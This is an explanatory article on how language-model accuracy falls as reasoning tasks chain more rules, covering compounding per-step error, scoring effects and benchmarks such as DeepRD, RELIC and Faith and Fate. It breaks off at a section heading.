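# How AI accuracy falls as reasoning tasks chain more rules together

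## What chaining rules means and what would count as a cliff

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, often carry out a single operation correctly but fail when a problem needs a dozen in a row. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, although the task takes little more than one-digit products, carrying and adding. Later models can handle much longer chains. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, lists of words and asked it to look up each word's number in a table and add the numbers up. It could process 2,176 words in one go and get the total right at least 80% of the time.

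Accuracy still tends to fall as the number of steps grows, and the dispute is over what kind of fall it is. A model that makes one error in every hundred steps will get most very long problems wrong simply because errors accumulate. A model that handles 20 steps almost perfectly but fails at 25 would need another explanation. People have called both patterns a cliff, but the word is more useful if it means only a fall steeper than accumulated errors would produce.

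### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to score every token in its vocabulary, selects one, appends it, and repeats the process with the longer text. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction* gives a simple example: after "Mary had a little", the likely continuation is "lamb". The procedure is serial because, as Raschka's *Autoregressive text generation* points out, the model cannot select token t+1 before token t exists.

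Each run through the network (a forward pass) uses the same fixed stack of layers, however hard the question is. So it matters a great deal whether the model may write anything down before it answers. In one-pass answering, it must give the result immediately, so any intermediate results have to fit inside the network's internal computation. With written reasoning, also called chain of thought, the model first writes the intermediate steps as text, which later passes take as input.

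Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, compared direct answers with written reasoning on three open models from 2024. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight arithmetic steps, Qwen-2.5-32B scored 39.9% when it had to answer directly and 93.8% when it could write out its working. Llama-3.1-8B went from 13.8% to 73.6%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that mostly asks for facts, written reasoning added less than five points for any of the three. (The 32-token limit on direct answers removed the room to store intermediate results, though an answer could still take more than one pass, since even a short number can take several tokens.) An accuracy figure for a chain of rules is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the model could write out its working.

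### Rules, chains and depth

A rule, in the sense used here, is a definite operation that turns one state, statement or string into another. A chain is a sequence of rules in which each works on the result of the one before. Take the word "planet" and apply three rules:

- reverse the word, which gives "tenalp"
- move the first letter to the end, which gives "enalpt"
- replace each vowel by the next vowel (a by e, e by i, and so on, with u going back to a), which gives "inelpt"

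The order of the rules matters. If we move the first letter before reversing, "planet" becomes "lanetp", then "ptenal", and after the vowel rule "ptinel". The vowel rule can go anywhere in this chain without changing the outcome, because it changes letters but not their positions. If x₀ is the starting word and fᵢ is the i-th rule, each step computes xᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ₋₁).

Researchers use exercises much like this one. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) chains symbol substitutions with shifts. One shift turns "TSKE3" into "SKE3T", and another turns that into "KE3TS". *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses shifts together with ROT-13, which moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet. These tasks are useful because a program can generate and mark any number of them, and the answer for a fresh random string is unlikely to be in the training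 data.

Chain depth is the number of rules that a solver must apply in sequence to reach the answer. Counting the rules in a problem can overstate its depth, because some rules can be combined. For example, reversing "planet" and then moving the first letter to the end can be done as one operation, by writing everything except the last letter backwards and then adding the last letter. A model that has learned this shortcut faces two steps where the experimenter counts three. Sinha and colleagues faced a more serious version of this problem with adding up a list of numbers, which looks like a long chain but which a network can in theory do in parallel, with a fixed number of layers. They therefore added a second task, multiplying a series of 2×2 matrices, for which theorists generally believe no such shortcut exists. Without written reasoning, the models they tested could not multiply even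 two matrices.

Dziri and colleagues represent branching problems as computation graphs, with a node for each intermediate value and an arrow from each value to those computed from it. Their "reasoning depth" is the length of the longest path from an input to the answer. Long multiplication has many nodes that a solver could compute in parallel, so the total work can be much larger than the depth.

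Compositional generalisation means handling novel combinations of familiar components, as Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Compositional Self-Improvement*. In practice the term covers two abilities. Suppose training included reversal followed by a shift, and a shift followed by the vowel rule. Reversal followed by the vowel rule would then be a new combination at a familiar depth, while a chain of six rules would be new in length. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) calls the first ability systematicity and the second productivity, and notes that productivity is now called length generalisation. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) complain in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that people often conflate the two. Both count as compositional generalisation here, but a model could have one without the other.

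### Tasks that resemble chains

Putting several tasks in one prompt also lowers accuracy, even when the tasks are unrelated. *REST* (2025) tested 34 reasoning models this way. DeepSeek-R1, which scored 97.0% on a standard mathematics test when given one question at a time, did substantially worse when given several at once. No problem in such a batch uses the answer to another, so the batch is only as deep as its deepest problem. A mistake on one problem also doesn't affect the others, whereas a mistake in a chain carries into every step that depends on it.

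Setting several constraints on a single answer, such as asking for a summary in bullet points and under 100 words, is a different case. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, call this "And", and reserve "Chain" for tasks that the model must complete one after another. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) still uses their categories. But their "Chain" is looser than the definition above, because a later task may depend on an earlier one but doesn't have to. In their example, which asks for the year the Mona Lisa was created, then the background, then the work's impact, a model could get the year wrong and the impact right.

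This matters because papers on constraints also use the word "cliff". *SciIF* (2026) measures how often scientific answers meet all of several stated requirements. Compliance fell fairly smoothly between two and five requirements for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1. For Qwen3-235b, it was low at two and three requirements and zero at four and above, which the paper calls a cliff. A fall from a low number to zero is weak evidence of an abrupt change, and the answers stayed comparatively accurate even when they failed to meet all the requirements together.

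Finally, applying a stated rule is a different task from discovering it. Someone who sees only that "enalpt" becomes "inelpt" might guess that a turns into e and e into i, but can't tell what happens to an o. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) distinguishes between inferring a rule from examples and applying it correctly to new objects, and requires a model to do both. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), a set of text games whose rules players must infer from demonstrations, separately scores whether a model acts on the rule efficiently and whether it can put the rule into words. A model may fail a discovery task because it inferred the wrong rule and applied it perfectly, and such a failure is not evidence about chaining.

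### Compounding

Let p be the per-step accuracy: the probability that one step is right, given that all the earlier steps were right. For a chain of n steps, the probability that every step is right is the product of these conditional probabilities,

P(all right) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

This product follows from the chain rule of probability and assumes nothing about language models. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) starts from the same product. Compounding adds one substantive assumption, that p is the same at every step, which reduces the product to pⁿ.

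The horizon is the depth at which success falls to some chosen level, usually 50%. Setting pᴴ = 0.5 and taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln p = ln 0.5, so

H = ln 0.5 / ln p.

Sinha and colleagues derive the same formula for any success level s, with ln s on top.

| Per-step accuracy p | Success at 10 steps | Success at 100 steps | Success at 1,000 steps | 50% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
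| 0.9 | 35% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | about 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | about 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% | about 693 steps |

When p is close to 1, the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate tenfold makes chains about ten times longer feasible. Raising single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% extends the horizon from 69 steps to 693, though the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps. This is why Sinha and colleagues warn that short tests can make progress appear to stall.

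A model that has made a mistake may still return to the right answer by luck. For a rule applied repeatedly, Dziri and colleagues derive an upper limit on success that accounts for this. If each step fails with probability ε and a wrong state returns to the right one with probability at most c, the limit levels off at c/(c + ε) as the chain grows. With ε at 1% and c at 0.1%, that is about 9%. Accuracy measured only on final answers can therefore level off above zero.

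A pⁿ curve can appear without chaining, because ten unrelated sums, marked right only if all ten are right, also give p¹⁰. Dziri and colleagues prove separate results for independent and repeated applications of a function, and both lead to exponential decline.

### How a smooth curve comes to look like a drop

Suppose p is 0.99 and an experimenter tests only depths 5 and 500. With compounding errors, the expected accuracy is 95% at depth 5 and 0.7% at depth 500. If the experimenter uses 40 problems at depth 500, the chance that the model solves none of them is about three in four. The published chart would then show near-perfect performance followed by total failure, even though the model's accuracy on each step stayed the same. Tests at depths 50, 100 and 200 would have shown the gradual decline.

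Scoring by exact match, which gives credit only when the whole answer is right, adds to the effect. In the "planet" example, a model might reverse the word to "tenlap", with two letters swapped, then apply the other rules correctly and get "inlept". That answer scores zero, even though four of its six letters are in the right place and two of the three operations were correct. Exact match also makes letter errors compound within a step. If a model gets each letter right 99% of the time, independently, it gets a six-letter word right about 94% of the time, and its horizon shrinks from 69 steps to about 12.

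Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument about abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. When they rescored the same arithmetic outputs from OpenAI's GPT-3 family by the number of wrong tokens, the jump became a gradual improvement. Over 92% of the sudden abilities that others had catalogued on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under exact match or one other all-or-nothing score. All-or-nothing scoring has the same effect on chains. At a fixed depth of 50, raising p from 0.9 to 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999 increases success from 0.5% to 8%, 61% and 95%.

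Scoring does not explain every jump, though. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models on addition from many random starting points, and the runs still fell into separate clusters when a continuous error score replaced exact match. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several checks before anyone claims a jump, including a continuous score, a breakdown by difficulty and a varied set of prompts. The decline that compounding produces is real whatever the scoring, since a mostly correct answer is of little use to someone who needs the exact fiftieth state of a calculation.

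### Telling a cliff from compounding

The test for a cliff is to estimate p, the success rate per step, on short chains, raise it to the power of the longer depth, and check whether observed success falls reliably below that prediction. On a chart of the logarithm of success against depth, compounding at a constant p gives a straight line, and a cliff makes the line bend downward. For example, a model with a p of 0.99 for the first twenty steps and 0.8 after that would succeed on 9% of thirty-step chains, while compounding its early accuracy predicts 74%.

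*Beyond pass@1* (2026) applied a version of this test to ten models working as agents and reported that success fell more steeply than compounding predicts for most of them. Qwen3 30B's success rate on short tasks predicted 33% success on tasks about four times as long, but the observed rate was 22%. Longer tasks may also contain harder steps, so the comparison is reliable only to the extent that the short and long tasks are otherwise similar. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this problem by keeping a task's content fixed and varying only its depth.

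Averages can also mislead in the other direction, hiding a cliff when a test mixes easy and hard problems. If half the problems have p = 1 and half have p = 0.8, average accuracy is 90% at one step and 55% at ten steps. Compounding the 90% average would predict only 35% at ten steps.

Any reported collapse raises the questions of whether accuracy falls faster than compounding predicts and, if so, why. Chapra and colleagues expect pⁿ to be too optimistic because one error corrupts the context for every later step. That can't be the whole explanation when the score requires every step to be right, because the first error already makes the attempt fail. Under that scoring, accuracy falls faster than pⁿ when p drops with depth even though every earlier step is correct. Sinha and colleagues observed such a drop in the smaller models they tested, which were less accurate at the hundredth turn than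 at the first even with an error-free history. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect under the same conditions.

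## Controlled tests on artificial chains of rules

In 2020, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson introduced RuleTaker, an early test that varied chain depth on artificial problems. Transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, received a set of facts and rules and answered questions that took inferences of different depths. ProofWriter, a 2021 follow-up, also covered the proofs, which helps because a model can guess a true-or-false answer but rarely a whole proof. Later logic tests such as LogiQA and FOLIO cover more kinds of reasoning. But in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) object that such tests often vary wording, world knowledge, irrelevant content and depth at once, which makes it hard to say what caused an error.

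### Fragments remembered from training

In 2023, Dziri and colleagues tested models on long multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and picking non-adjacent numbers from a list to make the largest possible sum. A short program can solve each task.

To multiply 7 by 49, a solver multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, writes down the 3 and carries the 6. It then multiplies 7 by 4 to get 28, adds the 6 to get 34, and joins 34 and 3 to get 343. Each of these values is a node in the computation graph. Since 28 doesn't depend on 63, the longest path runs from the inputs through 63, 6 and 34 to 343. Longer numbers make this path longer and leave more partial results to add at the end.

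GPT-4 was close to perfect on the smallest problems of each kind and close to zero on the largest, which in multiplication involved two five-digit numbers. When multiplying two three-digit numbers, ChatGPT scored 55%, slightly below GPT-4's 59%. Adding solved examples to the prompt barely helped. Examples that also showed the working raised GPT-4's accuracy at most sizes, but accuracy still fell to zero as the problems grew.

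More training didn't fix this either. Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect at the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included every intermediate step. They continued one run for 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000, to see if the general procedure would emerge late, but it didn't. To test whether the way GPT-3 splits numbers into tokens caused the failures, they también trained the smaller GPT-2 XL from scratch on 90 million examples with one token per digit. That model failed to multiply pairs of three-digit numbers, even though its training went up to pairs of four-digit numbers.

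The researchers think the models were doing "linearized subgraph matching", which means stringing together stretches of calculation they had seen before instead of running the general procedure. For each value in a model's written working, the researchers took the whole calculation leading up to it and searched for the same calculation in the training data. They found matches significantly more often for problems the model got right than for problems it got wrong.

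Two other findings fit this account. When the fine-tuned model gave the right answer to a four-by-two-digit multiplication, a size missing from its training, its working contained at least one error 82.3% of the time, so in those cases the answer can't have come from the working. Models also often got the first and last digits of a product right when the rest was wrong. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can learn it as a small table.

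The frequency evidence is only a correlation, and difficulty could also explain it. Calculations with zeros, ones and small digits are easy, and short fragments of a calculation are both easier and more common than long ones. Separating the effects of frequency and difficulty would require varying how often a fragment appears in a model's training data while keeping its difficulty fixed.

The errors appear to compound. Dziri and colleagues distinguish local errors, where the model performs the wrong operation on correct inputs, from propagation errors, where it performs the right operation on an incorrect value from an earlier step. Propagation errors were usually more common. So the models could mostly carry out single steps, but an early mistake made every result that depended on it wrong.

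All of these tests ran between January and May 2023, before reasoning models existed. In later tests by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 kept running totals over more than 2,000 words, which are far longer than any calculation in this set. The zero scores therefore apply to the models of early 2023 and don't establish the inherent limit on transformers that Dziri and colleagues suspected.

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate experiment that also counts against the broader idea that models only repeat familiar patterns. The researchers described invented languages to several models without giving example outputs. The languages had rules that went against the usual patterns of text. Some models produced translations that matched the answer key exactly, which shows that a model can follow an unfamiliar rule from its description alone.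 The experiment does not show how many such rules a model can chain.

### Straight chains

The simplest deep problem is a chain in which every rule leads to exactly one other. Islam and colleagues tested 16 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on chains such as "If X₀ then X₁. If X₁ then X₂", with random nonsense words replacing the X's. They told each model that X₀ holds and asked whether the last item in the chain is true, false or indeterminate. They doubled the chain depth repeatedly from 1 to 128 and ran 20 trials at each depth.

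The number of steps hardly affected accuracy. At 128 steps, eleven models scored 100%, three scored 95%, and two versions of DeepSeek-R1 scored 85% (14 billion parameters) and 70% (8 billion). Islam and colleagues excluded answers that hit the length limit, so a few results are based on fewer than 20 valid trials, including one perfect score based on only three.

The correct answer to every problem is "True", so a model that always answers "True" would score 100% at any depth without reading the rules. Islam and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend balanced answers in future versions.

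The correct answer was always "True", and there is some reason to think this affected the results. Seven of the models were ordinary instruction-tuned models limited to 128 tokens per response, too few to write out a 128-step derivation, yet all seven scored 100% at depth 128. The models that made mistakes were all reasoning models, which had room to trace the chain and so more opportunity to go wrong. However, not all seven instruction-tuned models answered "True" to every prompt. Phi-4-mini, for example, dropped to 80% when the prompt contained 128 irrelevant rules, although "True" was still always correct.

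Islam and colleagues also tested contradictions by adding the statement that X₂ is false to a five-step chain that implies X₂. They counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. The seven instruction-tuned models mostly answered "True", as before. Six never answered "Indeterminate", and the seventh did so once in 320 trials. The nine reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%. The effect of the contradiction's position varied by model. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered correctly 90% of the time when the contradiction came after the chain and 55% when it came before, while two larger reasoning models did better when it came first.

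These scores are a weaker measure of logical ability than they seem, because the prompt never told the models to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, so "True" is a defensible answer. The chain also had only five steps, so its depth can't explain the failures.

A test that asks for the whole path is much harder to pass by guessing. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of arrows between numbered points and asked for a route from one point to another, which had to be valid from start to finish. Some problems were straight chains of 2 to 1,536 steps. They tested two ordinary language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. All four lost accuracy on the longest chains.

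Rameshkumar and colleagues then listed the arrows in the order of travel, and all the models became nearly perfect. The route was just as long, but the models could read each arrow from the next line instead of searching the whole list for it. The researchers take this as evidence that reasoning ability, not the permitted length of the output, was the limit. The result does rule out output length, but it also shows that the reasoning difficulty here was finding the next rule in a jumbled list, not following a long sequence of rules. Islam and colleagues' template lists the links of each chain in order, so their task resembles the easier version of this one.

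### Branches and dead ends

Most problems in this dataset, DeepRD, have branches. Suppose the arrows are 2→3, 4→1, 3→6, 5→4 and 5→3, and the question is how to get from 5 to 6. From 5, a solver can go to 4, which leads only to a dead end at 1, or to 3, which leads to 6. The solver has to look two steps ahead to tell which first move is right.

Rameshkumar and colleagues define lookahead as the number of rounds of exploring outwards from the start needed to determine the correct first move. A straight chain of any length has a lookahead of 1, because only one first move is possible. Lookahead therefore measures how hard it is to choose a rule, separately from how many rules must be applied, which is the path length.

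Older tests required little lookahead. On the hard section of NLGraph, an earlier collection of graph problems, o3-mini found a valid path 99% of the time and R1 96%, but the average lookahead was below 2. DeepRD's problems have lookaheads from 2 to 800, with 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches at the start. The reasoning models stayed accurate at much greater lookaheads than the ordinary models, but their accuracy dropped at lookaheads of roughly 100 to 200, and sooner when there were more branches. Rameshkumar and colleagues could afford to run the full o3 model only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, where it scored 10% with two branches and zero with more.

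They describe these drops as abrupt, but small errors compounding over many steps could alone produce a score as low as o3's 10%. A path with a lookahead of 300 has at least 300 steps, and a solver that gets 99.2% of its steps right would complete 300 in a row only about 9% of the time. The exact scores are also uncertain because each setting had only ten problems.

Rameshkumar and colleagues read R1's written reasoning in 20 cases, all with lookaheads of at least 300, in which it wrongly concluded that no path existed. In 15 of them, R1 had overlooked a listed arrow that it needed partway along the path. In the other five, it had missed one of the arrows leaving the starting point and so never explored the right branch. In another 20 cases, R1 gave an invalid path, and 16 of those paths contained an arrow that didn't exist. After overlooking an arrow, R1 typically carried on correctly along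 the wrong branch. Dziri and colleagues found that errors propagated in the same way in multiplication.

The reasoning models rarely ran out of tokens. They tended to write less as the lookahead increased, even though the problems needed more work.

The models did worse when the same graphs were written in English. Each arrow became a sentence such as "If someone is appddi, then they are moeodf", and the model had to give only the next step of the proof. The reasoning models began to fail at lookaheads between 10 and 64, well below the level at which they failed on lists of numbers. Accuracy settled near 50% with two branches and near 25% with four. Random guessing would produce the same rates, so these scores are not evidence of partial ability.

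Rameshkumar and colleagues compare these limits with the lengths of proofs in NaturalProofs, a collection of mathematical proofs. The median proof is about 16 lines long, and a quarter are longer than about 32. The comparison is loose because a finished proof presents its steps in order, and long chains were easy when their steps were in order. The researchers also altered single lines in some of these proofs and asked models to find the error. Accuracy was lower on long proofs, but the models also reported errors in unaltered proofs, partly because the collection is noisy.

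### Searching through a grammar

A formal grammar makes the search harder still. In *RELIC*, published in July 2026, Petty, Hu and colleagues gave models a set of rewriting rules and a string of symbols and asked whether the rules could produce the string. Suppose S can become A B, A can become C D, B can become E F, and C, D, E and F can become the words t43, t51, t66 and t72 respectively. Starting from S, these rules can produce "t43 t51 t66 t72" but not "t51 t43 t66 t72".

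In this small grammar, each symbol has only one possible replacement. The test grammars had up to 500 rules that each turn one symbol into two, and often had several rules for the same symbol. Each use of such a rule makes the string one symbol longer, so producing a string of 50 symbols takes exactly 49 uses, and the hard part is finding the right ones. The work for standard algorithms grows in proportion to the number of rules and to the cube of the string's length, so doubling the length means about eight times as much work.

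Petty and colleagues tested eight models, running the OpenAI ones in April and May 2025. Guessing would score 50%. The best model, o3, averaged 70.4%, followed by GPT-4.1-mini at 63.4% and o4-mini at 59.2%, while the three small open-weight models were at chance. Most models did well on small grammars and short strings. Accuracy dropped quickly at string lengths between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model. With close to 500 two-symbol rules, every model was at chance or below. This was the easier version of the test, because the strings that didn't belong to the grammar were random rather than near misses.

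As in DeepRD, the written reasoning grew with string length at first, peaked early (at around 12 symbols for o3), and then shrank, although the correct method needs far more steps for longer strings. To find out why, Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models. On short strings, the models often derived the string or showed that no derivation existed. On longer ones, they increasingly guessed, for example from the length of the string. GPT-5's classifications matched human ones in 83% of a sample of 62, so the exact proportions are uncertain. For o3 and o4-mini, whose reasoning OpenAI hides, the switch to guessing is inferred from their shrinking token counts.

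If the inference is right, accuracy fell to the guessing rate, whatever p had been, because the models stopped attempting the steps once a problem was too big. That differs from compounding in the pⁿ model, where a solver attempts every step and sometimes makes a mistake. If so, such a test can also underestimate what a model could do if it kept going. Petty and colleagues trained two small models on the task's correct answers, which didn't help, but those answers were only "Yes" or "No", with no derivations to learn from.

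### Programs joined end to end

Computer programs offer a more realistic kind of chain, since the output of one can be the input of the next. In *Playing Psychic*, Fang, He and colleagues (2026) built problems from one, two or three existing programs and gave them to DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model. The models had to work out what the combined program returns in one task, fill in missing blocks of code in another, and translate the programs into another language in a third.

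The table compares some of their results with the compounding prediction, which is the one-program accuracy squared or cubed.

| Task and model | One program | Two programs (predicted) | Three programs (predicted) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predict the output, R1 | 94.1% | 79.1% (88.6%) | 79.3% (83.4%) |
| Predict the output, QwQ | 82.6% | 74.5% (68.3%) | 72.4% (56.4%) |
| Fill in missing code, R1 | 69.5% | 17.4% (48.3%) | 16.2% (33.5%) |
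| Fill in missing code, QwQ | 48.9% | 12.9% (23.9%) | 9.4% (11.7%) |
| Translate Python to C, R1 | 82.4% | 86.0% (67.9%) | 85.2% (55.9%) |
| Translate Java to Fortran, QwQ | 42.4% | 27.6% (18.0%) | 11.3% (7.6%) |

Fang and colleagues call the pattern a cliff. R1's score on missing code fell from 69.5% to 17.4%, a much steeper drop than compounding would produce, but adding a third program lowered the score by only about one more point. If depth were the cause, the third program should also have lowered it substantially.

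Some of the drop between one program and two may come from a change in the prompt. With one program, the model must return the missing code as plain text, but with two or more it must return code that makes a pipeline of programs run correctly, in a structured format with a labelled entry for each program. Fang and colleagues attribute the drop to failures to carry values from one program to the next and to repetitive loops that used up the token limit.

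Filling in code also involves little chaining in the sense used here, and so does translation. Each program comes with its own description, so a model can complete or translate the second without knowing what the first one outputs. Only predicting the output requires the model to finish one program before starting the next. On that task, R1 scored below the accuracy expected from compounding, while QwQ scored above it.

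Two factors may help explain the results above the prediction. Fang and colleagues could join only programs whose inputs and outputs matched in type, so the joined problems may contain a different mix of easy and hard programs. Some functions also hide earlier mistakes. One of their examples returns only "space" or "no", so a model could be wrong about the input text and still get the right result.

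Random slips don't explain the failures on joined programs very well either. Fang and colleagues selected failed attempts whose reasoning looked unusual and had the model try again with extra guidance. When predicting output, R1 corrected 16 of 20 failures on single programs, but only 11 of 51 on two joined programs and 10 of 66 on three. If the original errors had been random, R1 should have succeeded on the second attempt nearly as often as its usual 79%.

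### What predicts failure better than depth

These tasks differ in how hard it is to find the next rule and in how much the solver has to keep track of.

| Task | Choosing the next rule | What the solver must keep track of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight chain, rules in order | Read the next line | The current item |
| Straight chain, rules shuffled | Find the one rule that fits | The current item |
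| Branching graph | Find every rule that fits, then pick one | The current item and the branches still to try |
| Long multiplication | The procedure fixes it | Carried digits and all the partial products |
| Grammar recognition | Try many rules on many substrings | Which symbols can produce which substrings |

A string of 50 symbols has 1,275 substrings, counted by position, and a standard algorithm may record something about each. A solver following a straight chain needs to store only its current position.

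Accuracy follows these differences more closely than it follows depth. In DeepRD, models handled straight chains much better than graphs with two branches, and with more branches they began to fail at a smaller lookahead. Islam and colleagues found that the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 17 of 20 right on chains of 128 steps, but only 13 of 20 on four-step chains mixed with 64 irrelevant rules. The samples are too small to show that the short chains were harder, but they clearly weren't easy, despite being 32 times shorter. Most of the other models they tested coped with that many irrelevant rules, so the effect varies by model.

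RELIC gives the best evidence, because Petty and colleagues tried to test every grammar on strings of all lengths from 1 to 50. Large and small grammars therefore required similar numbers of steps. The number of two-symbol rules was still the strongest predictor of failure among the four measures of grammar size. For o3, the correlation between the number of these rules and a score that balances both kinds of answer was −0.75, compared with −0.12 for the number of different words in the grammar. More rules mean more candidates to consider at each step, even when the derivation doesn't get longer.

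Dziri and colleagues found something similar using a measure called average parallelism, the number of nodes in a computation graph divided by its depth. Accuracy was lower on problems with higher average parallelism, which have more values to compute side by side. But in their tasks, larger problems tend to be both deeper and wider, so this result can't establish that width matters more than depth.

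The same confusion affects most tests that vary depth, because a longer shuffled chain is also a longer list to search. If the chance of overlooking the right rule is proportional to the length of the list, doubling the depth doubles both the number of searches and the chance that each one fails, so the expected number of errors quadruples. A model that solves 90% of 50-step problems would then solve about 66% at 100 steps, 19% at 200 and 0.1% at 400, whereas compounding at a constant p would predict 81%, 66% and 43%. The first set of numbers would pass the test for a cliff, although the model has no particular difficulty with depth. An experimenter could separate the effect of depth from that of list length by padding the short problems with irrelevant rules until every list is the same length.

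## How accuracy falls with length: fitted curves

When a chain's rules are given in a shuffled list, a longer chain makes every step harder, so accuracy falls faster than it would if the error rate per step stayed constant. Several groups have fitted formulas to declines like this. Most tests record only whether the final answer was right, so the shape of the curve is often the only evidence of what happened at the intermediate steps.

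### Candidate shapes

Let S(n) be the success rate on chains of n steps. With a constant per-step accuracy p,

S(n) = pⁿ = e^(−λn), where λ = −ln p.

For small error rates, λ almost equals the error rate 1 − p. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives this exponential curve by assuming that steps fail independently.

Suppose instead that the error rate starts at a and rises by b with every step. The expected errors over n steps then add up to about an + bn²/2, which puts a quadratic term in the exponent:

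S(n) ≈ e^(−an − bn²/2).

A double-exponential curve falls faster still. Here the error rate is multiplied by a factor α for every step added to the chain:

S(n) = e^(−βnαⁿ⁻¹).

If α is 1, this is ordinary compounding. If α is even slightly above 1, the effect of a tiny β eventually grows large, and success drops to zero within a short range of lengths.

The error rate could also fall along the way, for example if getting started is the hardest part. The Weibull curve, which statisticians use to model the lifetimes of machines and people, allows for this. Its formula is S(n) = e^(−(n/s)ᵏ), where s sets the scale. The error rate is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1.

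The table shows one example of each shape, with the parameters chosen so that all four have a 50% horizon of 20 steps.

| Curve | Error rate | 5 steps | 10 steps | 40 steps | 80 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | Constant | 84% | 71% | 25% | 6% |
| Quadratic term (a = 0.02) | Rises steadily | 89% | 76% | 14% | 0.2% |
| Double exponential (α = 1.1) | Multiplies | 96% | 87% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
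| Weibull (k = 0.6) | Falls | 74% | 63% | 35% | 20% |

The first two curves are close together until well past the horizon, so it takes many trials to tell them apart. With only 20 trials per depth, as in the test by Islam and colleagues, a score of 70% has a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 86%.

Reading error rates off such a curve also requires that the first 20 steps of a 40-step problem be just like a 20-step problem. Zhao (2026) calls this the prefix assumption in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. The shuffled list violates it because even the first step is harder when the chain is long. A bend in the curve can therefore mean either that a model gets worse as it works through a problem or that long problems are harder throughout.

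### A constant error rate

Chapra and colleagues fitted the exponential curve to the accuracy of five models on three types of task, each 5 to 50 steps long, with 40 trials at each length. None of the five was a reasoning model.

- In Alien Grid, the model rotates a 3×3 grid of numbers, swaps its corners and shifts its rows.
- In Symbolic Pointers, seven variables hold different digits, and each step moves the digits around or sets one variable to the sum of two others, without ever letting two variables share a digit.
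- In Social Logic, each step adds an alliance or rivalry among ten agents. The model has to work out everything that follows from it and finally say how one agent stands towards another.

The curve fits best for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Symbolic Pointers. The fitted p of 0.987 predicts 94% accuracy at 5 steps, 72% at 25 and 52% at 50, and the model scored 98%, 80% and 55%. The fit is worse on Alien Grid, where a p of 0.929 predicts 48% at 10 steps and 4% at 45, but the model scored 25% and 15%. On a logarithmic chart these points bend upwards, whereas a sudden collapse in accuracy would bend them downwards. Some long problems may have been easier than others, and some wrong grids evidently turned back into right ones, because 21% of Claude's correct answers on this task followed an incorrect step.

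Social Logic was the hardest task, and Chapra and colleagues report that every model collapsed on it by step 5. Claude did best, with a fitted p of 0.863. Its 50% horizon is therefore

H = ln 0.5 / ln 0.863 = 0.693 / 0.147 ≈ 4.7 steps.

So compounding alone puts accuracy below one half by step 5, and the collapse needs no cliff to explain it.

The 0.863 is only a rough summary, though. It implies 48% accuracy at depth 5 and 23% at depth 10, but Claude scored 35% and 5%. The estimate is higher because Claude got a few correct answers between depths 25 and 50, where compounding predicts almost none. Many of those were probably lucky, since 56% of Claude's correct answers in Social Logic came after faulty reasoning. Fitting depth 5 alone gives a p of about 0.81, which predicts 12% at depth 10, or about five correct answers in 40. Claude got two, a difference that chance could explain. Gemini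 2.0 Flash fits less well. It fell from 13 correct answers in 40 at depth 5 to none at depth 10. Under compounding, that would happen only about 1% of the time if its true success rate at depth 5 were exactly 13 in 40, but the true rate could easily have been lower. The shortest chains had five steps, so there is no data on how accuracy falls before then.

Chapra and colleagues suspect that the transformer architecture causes the early collapse, but their own prompt experiment gives some reason to doubt this. At depth 15, Claude got none of 20 problems right with the standard prompt, and telling it to restate every belief after each step didn't help. Claude got 20% right when the prompt labelled each agent's position with a slot marker.

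### An error rate that rises with every step

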